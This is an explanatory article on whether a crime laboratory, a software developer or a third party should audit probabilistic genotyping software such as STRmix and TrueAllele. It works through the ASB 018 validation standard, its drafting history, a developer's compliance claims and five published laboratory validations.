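# Who should audit an AI system: the laboratory that uses it, its developer, or a third party

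## DNA interpretation software and the three parties who could audit it

An audit of an AI system, or of any software that informs decisions about people, checks the system against stated expectations so that someone is accountable for the result. Many organisations that depend on such software did not build it. A hospital buys a diagnostic model, a bank licenses a credit score, and a crime laboratory licenses a program that interprets DNA. Three parties could check the software: the developer that supplies it, the organisation that uses it, or a third party that does neither. Standards often require the check without specifying who must do it.

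Forensic DNA testing is the best documented case. US laboratories have used probabilistic genotyping software in criminal cases since 2009, when results from a program called TrueAllele first reached a US courtroom in the murder case Commonwealth v. Foley. The software compares how well a DNA sample fits competing accounts of whose DNA it contains, which matters most when the sample contains several people's DNA or when the DNA is scarce or damaged. The software is a statistical model of DNA data and very different from a chatbot, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a case study in algorithm auditing because the testing arrangements resemble those in hiring, healthcare and social services. Laboratories already cite compliance with ASB 018, a 2020 standard for validating the software, when they ask judges to accept its results.

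Laboratories have adopted DNA interpretation software quickly. About 10 used it in 2016 and almost 90 in 2023, according to figures that Todd Bille of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives presented at a March 2024 workshop (National Academies, *Probabilistic Genotyping*, 2024). More than a dozen programs exist, but TrueAllele and STRmix lead the US market. In March 2025, STRmix's makers reported in *Software Has Produced Usable DNA Evidence in More Than 690,000 Cases Worldwide* that 91 US organisations used it. Their undated page *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*, written after the program's fall 2025 release, gives 100 US laboratories and more than 700,000 cases worldwide. These totals come from the supplier and measure adoption, not accuracy.

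### From swab to courtroom

Suppose an officer swabs the grip of a pistol. At the laboratory, a technician extracts the DNA, copies chosen stretches many times (a step called amplification) and runs the copies through an instrument that sorts them by length. The instrument produces a chart of peaks, each marking a fragment of a particular length. One person normally has at most two lengths at any location in the DNA, so five genuine peaks at a location point to at least three people. When people share lengths, as they often do, their peaks overlap and the mixture looks as if fewer people contributed.

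Chance and human judgement both affect the data before the software receives it. Norah Rudin, a forensic DNA consultant, told the National Academies workshop that an analyst who amplifies the same sample five times may get five different results. The laboratory also sets an analytical threshold, the height below which it treats a peak as background noise. A different threshold can change how many people seem to be in the sample.

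The analyst now gives STRmix the profile from the pistol, a reference profile from the person of interest, an estimate of the number of contributors, and two competing propositions, such as that the person of interest and one unknown person left the DNA, or that two unknown people did. STRmix then generates hundreds of thousands of candidate profiles, calculates how closely each resembles the observed mixture, and returns a likelihood ratio.

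The ratio is the probability of the DNA data if the first proposition is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

LR = Pr(O | H1) / Pr(O | H2)

where O stands for the observed data and H1 and H2 for the propositions. To get each probability, as Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, the program goes through the genotypes that could lie behind the peaks. It multiplies the probability that a genotype would produce those peaks by the probability of that genotype under the proposition, and adds up the products.

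An invented example with one contributor and one location shows the arithmetic. The chart has a strong peak at length 12 and a faint one at length 14. The model gives peaks like these a probability of 0.9 if the source's genotype is 12,14, and 0.1 if it is 12,12 and the faint peak is an artefact. The person of interest is 12,14, so under H1 only that genotype is possible and the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 0.9. Under H2 the source is a stranger, and 5% of the population are 12,14 and 4% are 12,12. The denominator is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.049. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.049, or about 18, so the data are about 18 times more probable if the person of interest is the source than if a stranger is.

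A ratio of 18 multiplies the odds that the person left the DNA, but it is not the probability that they did. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, the ratio raises them to 18 to 1,000, and the person is still probably not the source. But real profiles cover many locations, and the usual models treat these as independent and multiply their ratios. Ten locations with a ratio of 18 each would give a combined ratio above three trillion.

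For a mixture, each candidate is a set of genotypes, one for each contributor the analyst says there is. If three people left DNA and the analyst enters two, the program has to account for three people's peaks with two genotypes. A true contributor may then fit none of the plausible sets, and the ratio falls towards zero. Gill and colleagues, who include developers of these programs, describe an exercise in which STRmix users in many laboratories interpreted the same mixtures. Of 173 responses on one mixture, nine wrongly excluded a contributor because the respondent had assumed one person too few. The other ratios ranged from about 20,000 to about four million, mostly because respondents used different settings in the separate program that reads the peaks. On a second mixture, all 176 responses were within a factor of about thirteen of one another. A laboratory's answer can therefore be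 wrong even when the program is consistent, and a test that supplied the correct number of contributors would have missed all nine errors.

Testing is also difficult because, as Rudin also noted, nobody knows what the likelihood ratio for a given mixture ought to be. But a tester who prepares a mixture knows whose DNA went into it, and can count wrong inclusions and exclusions. The tester can also check how often people who did not contribute get high ratios, since a ratio above some value x should turn up at most once in every x of these comparisons. If a laboratory compared 10,000 non-contributors with its test mixtures, it should expect no more than about ten ratios above 1,000. If it found 50, it would have good reason to suspect a fault.

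Before a jury hears DNA software results, a judge may hold an admissibility hearing to decide whether they are reliable enough. Cybergenetics, which develops TrueAllele, claimed more than 50 successes in a June 2026 press release, *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges*. That is the developer's count of its own wins, and judges sometimes exclude results from this kind of software. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, U.S. v. Ortiz and U.S. v. Johnston, in which the court excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits established by the laboratory's own testing. In a third, U.S. v. Lewis, the court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds.

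### Validation, verification and audit

Those bounds come from validation, the empirical testing of a method before anyone uses it on real cases. Developmental validation, often done by the developer, establishes that a new method works and where its limits lie. Internal validation tests the method under one laboratory's own conditions. The FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025) define it as an accumulation of test data within the laboratory to demonstrate that established methods perform as expected there. That edition governs laboratories that process samples from known people for the national DNA database. An older FBI document, *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Labs*, uses almost the same wording for laboratories that handle crime-scene evidence.

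Internal validation establishes the operational range, the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. Analysts describe this range by features such as the number of contributors, the proportions of their DNA, and the total amount of DNA. For example, a laboratory that has tested mixtures of DNA from up to four people has no demonstrated basis for reporting on a mixture from five.

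A developer's results do not show that a method will work in every laboratory, because laboratories differ in their instruments, procedures and samples. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM) is a body of forensic practitioners that recommends changes to the FBI's standards. Its draft *Validation Guidelines for DNA Analysis Methods* (2026) allows a laboratory to rely on another laboratory's published developmental validation, but requires it to conduct internal validation studies on samples like the ones it typically receives before it uses the method on forensic samples.

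Verification is a smaller job than validation. It checks that a method already validated elsewhere meets its stated performance when the user applies it. Software engineers define the two terms differently. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, told the National Academies workshop that verification means checking whether the builders built the product correctly, and validation means checking whether they built the right product. A crime laboratory can therefore complete its internal validation even if no one has verified the code in Matthews's sense.

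Whether an internal validation is also an audit depends on the definition of an audit. The FBI defines an audit as an on-site inspection of how far a laboratory fulfils specified requirements, so a quality manager in a crime laboratory would expect an auditor to inspect the validation, not to perform it. In research on algorithms, Birhane and colleagues define an audit more broadly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Jin and colleagues use this definition to count internal validation as an audit. Internal validation fits most of it. The target is the software, the definition of validation refers to specifications set in advance, and the rulings in Ortiz and Johnston show that the results can have consequences.

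A laboratory that validates a program is only partly independent. It is a separate organisation from the developer and is free to find faults that the developer missed, but it has usually chosen and paid for the program and wants to start using it. Its analysts' estimates are also part of the process that produces the evidence, so the laboratory is testing its own work, and no outsider has examined what the analysts do. It makes sense to use the word "audit" for any assessment against stated expectations that is meant to make someone answerable, including internal validation, and to treat independence as a matter of degree.

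### Where the lines between the parties fall

Papers on AI auditing differ in how they classify auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classifies them by who hired them. An internal auditor comes from within the organisation, an external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor is an outsider it has not hired, such as a regulator or a journalist. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) classifies auditors by their relation to the developer, and calls a contractor that works for the developer a second party. Neither paper would count a consulting firm hired by the developer as a third party, but the first would call it an external auditor and the second would call it a second party.

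| Who does the audit | Cen and Alur | Hartmann and colleagues | Usage here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Internal | First party | Developer |
| A contractor that the developer pays | External | Second party | Third party, though a paid one |
| A crime laboratory testing software it licenses | Internal, if the laboratory is auditing its own work | No clear place | Deploying organisation |
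| A regulator, journalist or non-profit with no contract | Third party | Third party | Third party |

The crime laboratory fits badly because both schemes are designed for a single audited organisation, and here there are two, the program's developer and the laboratory that uses it. A laboratory that licenses the software did not develop it, so it is not a first party under Hartmann and colleagues' definition. Nor is it a contractor selling audits to the developer, although it does have a contract with the developer. Here, a third party therefore means anyone who is neither the developer nor the deploying organisation, whoever pays. Payment still matters a great deal because it affects how independent the third party is.

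Here, a "laboratory" is an organisation that uses the software, such as a crime or clinical laboratory. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are often called laboratories too, but here they are called developers.

One organisation can also be two of the parties. According to Cybergenetics' press release *TrueAllele helps over 700 agencies unlock hidden information from DNA evidence*, almost 200 public and private laboratories send the company data that standard software could not interpret. For those samples, Cybergenetics runs its own program on real evidence, so it is both the developer and a user.

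### Four roles behind one question

Auditing a system can mean running the tests, reviewing the results, approving the system for use, or answering for it if it goes wrong, and different people may do each of these. This can make it hard to say yes or no when asked whether a laboratory audited its software. For example, a developer's staff could run the laboratory's test mixtures through the program and write up the results. A scientist at the laboratory could review the write-up, and a manager could approve the software. Two years later, a defence lawyer could question an analyst in court about the software, even though the analyst had no part in any of this work.

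The FBI standards require every laboratory to have a technical leader, a full-time employee who is accountable for its technical operations. This person evaluates and approves all validations and all new or modified methods, and can suspend the laboratory's work. A contract employee cannot hold the post, so a laboratory cannot hand the approval to its software supplier. The standards are less strict about who runs the tests. Their definition of internal validation calls for test data from "within the laboratory", so the work must happen there, but it does not specify whose staff must do it.

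## What the forensic standard ASB 018 requires, and of whom

ASB 018, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), is the standard that crime laboratories cite in court. It too uses the phrase "within the laboratory" without specifying whose staff must run the tests. The board is part of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), and its drafting committees are open to anyone with a material interest in the subject. In the board's standards, "shall" marks a mandatory provision that an assessor can check, and "should" marks good practice.

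The requirements apply to laboratories. The standard mentions developers, but no sentence containing "shall" has a developer as its subject. Clause 1.2 only advises laboratories to review their existing validations and supplement them where necessary, so the standard does not bind every laboratory equally. Several commenters on the drafts wanted this to be mandatory, since many laboratories had already validated their software. The AAFS Standards Board refused and replied that it did not mean the standard to be retroactive, according to *Approval of ASB 018*, its list of comments and replies from the November 2018 round.

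### The duties, clause by clause

Clause 4.1 requires the laboratory to validate the software before using it on casework. Validation must include both developmental and internal studies, and both must cover accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Accuracy studies check the program's calculations against answers worked out by hand or with another program, which is possible only for simple samples. Sensitivity is the program's ability to support the presence of someone who contributed DNA, and specificity is its ability to support the absence of someone who did not. Precision studies measure how much the likelihood ratio varies when the program analyses the same data again.

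| Clause | What has to happen | Who must do it, according to the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Validate the system before casework | The laboratory |
| 4.1.1 | Include developmental and internal studies | The developer or another laboratory may do the developmental studies; no one named for the internal ones |
| 4.1.2 | Test the four properties in developmental validation | No one named |
| 4.1.3 | Test the four properties in internal validation, on internally generated profiles | No one named |
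| 4.1.4 | Test the settings that users change from run to run | No one named, but the laboratory decides which settings |
| 4.1.5 | Test several propositions, and the effect of a wrong number of contributors | No one named |
| 4.1.6 | Work out which types of sample to test, and how many of each | The laboratory |
| 4.2 | Publish the scientific basis of the software in peer-reviewed journals | No one named |
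| 4.3 | Derive interpretation protocols from the internal validation | No one named |
| 4.4 | Decide whether a software change calls for new tests | No one named, but the laboratory must justify doing none |
| 4.5 | Document and keep the studies that the laboratory conducts | The laboratory |
| 4.6 | Record the settings used in each analysis | The laboratory |
| 4.7 | Check the chosen settings on fresh data before casework | The laboratory |
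| 5 | Review and approve the documentation | The laboratory's DNA technical leader, or equivalent |

The laboratory therefore plans the validation, checks its settings, keeps the records and approves the paperwork. But clauses 4.1.3 to 4.1.5, which cover the experiments that show how often the software errs, open with "internal validation studies shall" and don't say who is responsible if a test isn't run. Jin and colleagues also noticed that most of the requirements apply to the study, and that the few that apply to the laboratory do not make clear which parts of the work it must do.

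Annex A of the standard, which is normative (binding), goes further than the clauses. Its entry on clause 4.1.3 reads "the laboratory shall perform sufficient studies" to deal with the variability in DNA testing and interpretation. The foreword likewise states that each laboratory needs to perform its own internal studies. The standard therefore names the laboratory as the performer of internal validation, though only in supporting text. The annex's opening lines are less definite. They offer help to the personnel who develop the validation and any who carry it out, without specifying who employs either group.

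AAFS has also published a summary of the standard for general readers, *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*. The April 2023 version describes validation studies for the developer and the user laboratory to conduct and retain, but it does not divide the work between them. An undated version is less precise in one sentence, which describes the studies as done by a developer and "within a DNA testing laboratory". AAFS warns that its factsheets are not interpretations of the standards.

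Some duties also depend on work by the developer that the standard does not clearly assign. Under clause 4.1.3, an internal validation must stay within the range of conditions that the developmental validation covered. If a developer has tested mixtures of up to five people and a laboratory wants to interpret mixtures of six, someone must first do more developmental validation, but the clause does not specify who. Software updates raise a similar problem. Under Annex A, the laboratory is to base any new tests on the developer's list of changes, so if the list is incomplete, the laboratory may not know that it needs to test anything.

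### Three readings of "the laboratory shall validate"

Suppose a county laboratory licenses a program. Its technicians prepare 60 mixtures from volunteers' DNA and run them through the laboratory's instruments. They send the resulting profiles to the developer, whose statisticians estimate the number of contributors, run the program at their own office and write a report. The laboratory's technical leader reads and signs the report. Whether the laboratory has met clause 4.1 depends on what it means for a laboratory to validate a program.

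If ASB 018 requires the laboratory's own employees to do the tests, the county laboratory has not complied. If it requires the laboratory to direct the tests but lets others carry them out, the county laboratory has complied as long as it decided what to test and on which samples. If it requires the laboratory only to examine the results, the county laboratory would have complied even if the developer had also designed the tests and supplied the mixtures.

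Jin and colleagues used something close to the review-only reading when they checked published audits against the standard, asking whether each report described the laboratory as having at least some part in "conducting or reviewing" the study. They deliberately chose the most permissive interpretation of any ambiguous requirement to find out how little a laboratory could do and still comply. They left open whether a laboratory that reviews a developer's summary has validated the software, and they note that the people who assess laboratories may read the requirements differently.

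The review-only reading has one good argument in its favor. Clause 4.1 requires the laboratory to validate, and clause 4.1.1 makes developmental studies part of a validation. The developer may do those studies, and the foreword allows a laboratory to adopt and cite them. For the developmental part, a laboratory can therefore "validate" software by relying on tests that somebody else ran, and a developer could argue that the word should mean the same for the internal part.

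The rest of the text goes against this argument. The standard defines validation as a process of performing experiments, and Annex A has the laboratory performing them. Clause 5 already requires the technical leader to review the documentation, so clause 4.1 would add little if it required only a review. The permission to adopt other people's studies covers only developmental validation. Unlike the definition of internal validation, the definition of developmental validation says it may take place outside the laboratory that plans to use the software.

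The delegation reading is harder to rule out. Three provisions look as if they might exclude it:

- **Internally generated profiles.** Clause 4.1.3 requires test profiles that are "internally generated" and of known composition. The county laboratory's profiles are, because its own technicians made the mixtures and ran them on its own instruments. The phrase settles where the profiles come from, and does not settle who then runs the software on them. It would exclude a validation that used only the developer's stock of mixtures.
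- **Data acquired within the laboratory.** The definition of internal validation is the acquisition of test data "within the laboratory". If the test data are the DNA profiles, the county laboratory acquired them on its premises. If they are the likelihood ratios, it did not, because the program ran at the developer's office. But it could fix this by inviting the statisticians to work in its building, which would change nothing about who did the tests.
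- **No replacement by developmental validation.** Clause 4.1.1 forbids a laboratory to treat developmental validation as a replacement for internal validation. A laboratory that simply filed the developer's published studies would break this rule. The county laboratory has not, because the developer ran a new set of tests on the county's samples.

All three provisions fit the own-staff reading well, but none requires it. The wording of clause 4.5 gives that reading some further support. ASB 018 developed from a 2016 draft, *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, by the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a US body that proposes forensic standards. The draft required the laboratory to keep all "internal validation" studies. The published clause covers validation studies "conducted by the laboratory", while the matching entry in Annex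 A still has "internal validation". The drafters evidently expected laboratories to conduct internal validations themselves. If a developer conducted one, clause 4.5 would not cover it, and only the annex would oblige the laboratory to keep it.

The review-only reading therefore conflicts with binding text, and the weakest reasonable reading of the standard is delegation. Most of the drafters probably intended the own-staff reading, but the text does not exclude the developer's staff.

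Whether a laboratory delegates its validation or uses its own staff affects what the validation can detect. The developer's statisticians made the estimates in the county laboratory's validation, so it could not show how often the laboratory's own analysts assume too few contributors, the mistake behind the nine wrong exclusions in Gill and colleagues' exercise. If the standard is read as requiring the laboratory's own staff to do the validation, its analysts would at least run the software themselves, but they could still enter the true number of contributors, which they know because the laboratory made the mixtures. Clause 4.1.5 requires the studies to "consider" the effect of a wrong number, and a laboratory can do that by deliberately entering wrong numbers, without finding out how often its analysts get the number wrong.

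An assessor who read the standard as requiring the laboratory's own staff to do the validation would have trouble enforcing that reading, because the standard does not require the validation report to record who designed the tests, ran the software or estimated the number of contributors. The technical leader's approval would look the same whether the laboratory's staff, the developer or a third party had done the work.

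### How the drafters handled the question of who does the work

The board published the comments on its drafts with a reply to each, and they show that people raised the question early. The OSAC draft already defined internal validation as the accumulation of test data "within the laboratory". By the time the board invited comments on its own first version, the definitions of developmental and internal validation had largely been swapped, so "within the laboratory" appeared in the definition of developmental validation, which the developer often does elsewhere.

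Several people noticed this. According to the AAFS Standards Board's published record of that first round, the writer of comment 47 objected that the phrase "within the laboratory" suggested the laboratory had to do the work instead of the software's developers. The board did not endorse this reading of the misplaced phrase, but the comment shows that at least one person who knew the subject read it that way. The board moved the phrase to the definition of internal validation and otherwise kept the exchanged definitions.

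In comment 48, a commenter asked the standard to say explicitly that internal validation is the acquisition of test data "by and within the laboratory". That wording would have nearly settled the matter in favour of the own-staff reading. The board accepted the change "as 'within the laboratory'", so the word "by" was not added.

The record does not show that the board considered assigning the tests to the laboratory and decided against it. The board gave the same reply to comments 67 and 89, which had asked only for "within the laboratory" or "in the laboratory", so it may have chosen one wording to answer three similar requests. Comment 67 also included the argument that the definition should reflect the idea that laboratories must perform internal validation, and the board accepted the proposed phrase without disputing that argument. The board may have thought "within the laboratory" already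 implied "by the laboratory", or it may have wanted to leave room for outside help. The record is consistent with both and contains no explanation for the missing word.

The sentences that seem most relevant to the question came from discussions of other subjects. The annex's statement that the laboratory shall perform sufficient studies appears to come from the reply to comment 99, a request for a minimum number of test samples. The board refused to set a minimum because laboratories' needs differ. For example, a laboratory might test only a few four-person mixtures and decide on that basis not to interpret such mixtures at all. The board added an entry to the annex to explain why there was no fixed number, and that entry contains the words "the laboratory shall perform". Those words are binding, but they are weak evidence that the drafters had thought about developers running the tests.

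The rule that developmental validation shall not replace internal validation has a similar history. In the November 2018 round, a commenter worried that laboratories doing their own developmental validation would count the same experiments again as internal validation. The board accepted the comment and added the rule to clause 4.1.1. The rule was originally meant to prevent this double counting, not to address developers doing a laboratory's tests.

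SWGDAM has taken a different view of reuse. Its undated draft, *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, would let developmental studies satisfy some elements of internal validation if the same laboratory did both. But SWGDAM's definition of internal validation is stricter than ASB 018's in one respect. It covers the accumulation "and assessment" of test data within the laboratory, so having someone outside assess the data would be harder to defend.

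OSAC's draft also required the people who design and evaluate the validation studies to know how to calculate and explain likelihood ratios. The board weakened this by changing "shall" to "should". In the November 2018 round, a commenter asked the board to restore "shall", arguing that laboratory staff who lacked this knowledge were not competent to design the study. The board discussed the comment at a meeting in January 2019 and replied that the sentence would remain unchanged. The published standard omits the sentence, so it has no requirement about the competence of whoever designs the validation. The board's replies evidently don't fully reflect what it published.

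It is also unclear whether a single "laboratory" in ASB 018 can include several sites. OSAC's draft allowed sites with a common protocol to share one internal validation. The board's version left this out, and the board rejected a request to restore it (comment 39) as out of scope. SWGDAM's draft would allow sites in a multi-laboratory system to share their data, but would still have each site check that the software works there. Under ASB 018, a state police force with six sites has to decide for itself whether they count as one laboratory or six.

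### The independence condition

The first comment in the record made the most ambitious proposal about who should do the work. It proposed allowing the developer to conduct developmental validation only if a body fully independent of both the developer and the laboratory acquiring the software also conducted it. The comment cited software standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which had recommended independent review of these programs. The board replied only "Comment Accepted".

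Clause 4.1.1 of the published standard has no such condition. It lets the developer or another laboratory or agency conduct the developmental validation, so the developer can do all of it. The condition does not appear in the foreword, definitions, other clauses or annexes either. Annex A mentions third parties only as people who might later examine a laboratory's results or try to reproduce them.

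The record gives no reason for omitting the condition. Even in the first round, the board's replies to comments 37 and 38 quoted clause 4.1.1 without it. After the November 2018 round, the board added the sentence about replacement to the clause, but not the condition. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2019) lists only two comments from the last round, and neither mentions the condition. The omission could be a clerical error or a later change of mind, or "accepted" may have meant only that the board had taken note of the comment.

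The condition would have brought a third party into the developmental validation but would not have changed who does the internal validation. Without it, the standard does not require anyone other than the developer and the laboratory to test the software.

The board also rejected requests from several commenters to open the source code to inspection by the defence or independent experts. It said this was out of scope and that it was not a laboratory's place to hand over a developer's proprietary code. Other commenters wanted the software to be verified separately under IEEE standards. The board replied that this happens during developmental validation. The developer may conduct that validation alone, so it may be the only party that ever checks the code.

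Comment 101 was a more general warning that the standard was unspecific enough for laboratories to meet it with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board replied, "Non-actionable comment. No specifics provided." The comment form did require a specific proposed resolution with each comment, and this one had none. The board had argued elsewhere that detailed instructions would restrict laboratories too much. That is a reasonable objection to a fixed number of samples, but it has little bearing on who should test them. Years later, Jin and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as the commenter, based on five published audits that they judged compliant but unsatisfactory.

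### A developer's answers to the laboratory's duties

In July 2023 Cybergenetics, the maker of TrueAllele, published an account of how its product complies with the standard. *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* reproduces each requirement in full, followed by the company's answer. Many of the requirements are duties of "the laboratory", a term that does not refer to Cybergenetics.

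In response to the requirement to validate before casework, Cybergenetics says that TrueAllele has undergone more than 40 validation studies, eight of them in peer-reviewed journals, on samples with up to ten unknown contributors. For each of clauses 4.1.2 to 4.1.6, it gives the same short answer, that these studies have been conducted, and refers to an appendix. But clause 4.1.6 requires the laboratory to choose its samples according to how it intends to use the software. A county laboratory that sees mostly two-person mixtures would need different samples from a state laboratory that accepts five-person mixtures, so a single answer cannot show that both have chosen well.

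Cybergenetics' answer to clause 4.7 falls further short. The clause requires the laboratory to check its own settings on fresh data before it starts casework. Cybergenetics answers that sufficient testing takes place before it distributes new software. Such testing can find faults in the program, but it cannot show that a particular laboratory has set the program up correctly. The company argues that TrueAllele has no analytical or statistical parameters for users to set. Yet under clause 4.6 it lists the number of contributors and of computing cycles among the settings that the program stores for each request, and Annex A gives both kinds of setting as examples of what a user may change between runs.

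Clause 5 requires the laboratory's technical leader to review and approve the documentation. Cybergenetics answers that its own document describes TrueAllele's compliance. It does not name a technical leader at any laboratory, which would be hard to do because it says the description applies to all TrueAllele laboratories.

Cybergenetics also states that every TrueAllele laboratory performs an internal validation before using the program in casework, documents it, and ensures that it complies with the relevant standards. Without that statement, the company's answers would look like a claim to have done the laboratories' work for them. Read charitably, the document summarizes the evidence about the product, including evidence that laboratories have produced, and each laboratory still has to show that it has met its own duties. This would be consistent with ASB 018. But a reader who has only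 the company's document cannot tell which laboratory met which requirement.

The appendix, for example, lists 43 studies and has a table matching them to validation guidelines that SWGDAM issued in 2015. Seven studies appear in the row for overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors, which clause 4.1.5 of ASB 018 also requires internal validations to consider. The only laboratory validation on the list that postdates the standard's publication, a June 2023 study for the Metro Nashville Police Department's crime laboratory, is not among the seven. That study may still have covered the topic, because Cybergenetics warns that the table may omit some topics that a study covered. But while the answer "these studies have been conducted" is true of the collection as a whole, a laboratory needs to know whether its own validation included them.

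The same list shows that developers and laboratories often work on validations together. At least nine reports for US police and county laboratories name both Cybergenetics and the laboratory, including those for Baltimore, Georgia, Cuyahoga County and Nashville. Some reports name only a laboratory, such as those from the sheriff's departments of Richland and Beaufort counties in South Carolina. "NYSP TrueAllele Validation", from 2011, names only Cybergenetics. Joint authorship does not reveal who ran the tests, so these reports could fit either the own-staff or the delegation reading. But they do show that "all TrueAllele labs perform an internal validation study" can cover quite different divisions of labour.

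If the standard had included the missing independence condition, a strict assessor might have found that none of the eight developmental studies on the company's list came from a body fully independent of the developer. Seven have M. W. Perlin of Cybergenetics as an author. The eighth is a 2015 study led by Susan Greenspoon of the Virginia Department of Forensic Science, who was also a member of OSAC's drafting group. She had published a TrueAllele study with Perlin the year before.

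Cybergenetics, which describes itself as an independent forensic statistical consultant, also concludes that the standard's requirements for crime laboratories do not apply to it. Yet it interprets evidence for laboratories that send it their data. If the company is right, the duties in clause 4 would apply to a crime laboratory that ran TrueAllele on that data, but not to Cybergenetics when it runs the same program on the same data.

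Cybergenetics has written a similar document for ASB 020, a standard on how a laboratory develops and verifies its own protocol for interpreting mixtures. This document also describes, paragraph by paragraph, how the TrueAllele system complies with the standard.

A federal judge has treated compliance as a property of the software as well. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a firearms case, the defendant challenged DNA evidence from TrueAllele, and Chief Judge Matthew Brann found that the system complied with the relevant forensic science standards. Jin and colleagues report that these included the AAFS board's standards, and that the finding weighed in favour of admitting the evidence. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the admission of the evidence, according to ISHI News' *How Courts Decide Reliability*. Bove (2026) wrote the opinion, *United States of America v.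 Hunter Ryan Anderson*. But clause 4.1 places its duty on a laboratory, so two laboratories may run the same version of TrueAllele when only one of them has met that duty.

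## Who did the work in five published laboratory audits

Few laboratories publish their validations, so outsiders can rarely check who ran them. Butler (2024) points out in *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Test Results* that the FBI's standards have not required publication. But the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors (ASCLD) keeps a public repository of reports that laboratories volunteer. Jin and colleagues found five STRmix validations there, totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME), and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police.

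Only Maryland claims to comply with ASB 018. Three of the reports predate the standard, and New York's 2021 report does not mention it. Jin and colleagues therefore asked whether each report could be read as compliant. They identified 16 requirements in the standard that bear on internal validation and looked in each report for passages that could satisfy them. They then compared the reports with the standard's aims, which they had to infer from its text and from the AAFS factsheet. All five reports could be read as compliant, but they fell short of those aims.

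| Report | Year | Number of contributors in the main accuracy-of-support tests | Signs of the developer's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, STRmix v2.4 | 2016 | Users' estimates | Developer's copyright notice |
| Colorado, v2.5 | 2018 | Users' estimates | Memo about the developer's submission, and copyright notice |
| Palm Beach, v2.6.2 | 2019 | True number | Similarities that suggest the developer's template |
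| New York, v2.7 | 2021 | Consensus of five analysts | Developer's guide and spreadsheets |
| Maryland, v2.9.1 | 2024 | True number | Similarities that suggest the developer's template |

### Evidence that the developer took part

The best evidence of who did the work comes from Colorado. ESR, a New Zealand government research institute, and Forensic Science South Australia developed STRmix. The Colorado report opens with a memo in which the laboratory's quality director states that ESR "submitted the summary and associated data files" for the validation. The report also carries ESR's copyright notice. A laboratory that had run all its own tests would not normally need its supplier to send it the data files, so ESR probably did at least some of the computing and writing. But the memo does not show who designed the study, prepared the mixtures, or decided how many people each mixture seemed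 to contain.

There is much less evidence that ESR ran the tests for New York's v2.4 report. It consists only of ESR's copyright notice, which is weak evidence because a laboratory that started from the developers' reporting template could have left the notice in place. Jin and colleagues attribute the similarities among the reports partly to such a template, which STRmix's developers provide, and three of the laboratories use the same section letters: A for accuracy, D for sensitivity and specificity, and M for precision. NYC OCME's *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data* also states that OCME performed the v2.4 validation, although OCME could have "performed" it with considerable outside help.

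The v2.7 report shows a milder dependence on the developer. OCME prepared its samples in-house, mostly from cheek swabs, but followed the developer's validation guide as well as SWGDAM's guidelines. To test accuracy, it compared STRmix's likelihood ratios for six one-person profiles with ratios calculated "by hand" in a spreadsheet that the developers had supplied, and the results matched. The formulas are published, so anyone could repeat the calculations, but OCME's check would miss a mistake that the developers had made in both the program and the spreadsheet.

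Other validation reports disclose more about the developer's part. Hornyak, Bowkley and Perlin, who all worked for Cybergenetics, wrote *TrueAllele® Validation on PowerPlex® 16 HS Mixture Data* (2014). They record that the Cuyahoga County Medical Examiner's Office emailed them the data files in June 2014, and they dated their report 15 July. The FBI's STRmix validation, *Internal validation of STRmix™* by Moretti, Just and colleagues, has three of the program's developers among its eight authors. Neither case proves anything about Colorado, but both make it less surprising that ESR would have helped there.

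### Who counted the contributors

A validation measures how well users count contributors only if the users do the counting themselves. Palm Beach and Maryland entered the true number of contributors when they tested sensitivity and specificity, so their results show how STRmix performs when the analyst counts correctly, which nobody can guarantee in casework. In a separate experiment, both laboratories changed the number and measured the effect on the likelihood ratio. That experiment shows how a miscount changes the ratio, but not how often analysts miscount.

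New York and Colorado used estimates. Jin and colleagues suspect that ESR's staff may have made Colorado's. If so, the results reflect ESR's training and procedures, and readers could learn little from them about the Colorado analysts who later had to interpret evidence and defend it in court.

New York's v2.7 report is the most informative of the five on this point. Five trained analysts estimated the number of contributors to each sample by consensus, because OCME wanted the test to resemble casework. They underestimated 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, taking 18 for four-person mixtures and seven for three-person mixtures. They also underestimated 37 of 80 four-person mixtures. Errors could be more frequent if a single analyst makes the estimate in casework.

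NYC OCME also reported how often people who really had contributed got a likelihood ratio below 1, which is evidence against their having contributed:

| True number of contributors | Ratios below 1 when analysts counted too few | Ratios below 1 when analysts counted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 16 of 30 | 22 of 254 |
| Three | 12 of 27 | 11 of 225 |
| Four | 54 of 144 | 6 of 172 |
| Five | 54 of 125 | 0 of 25 |

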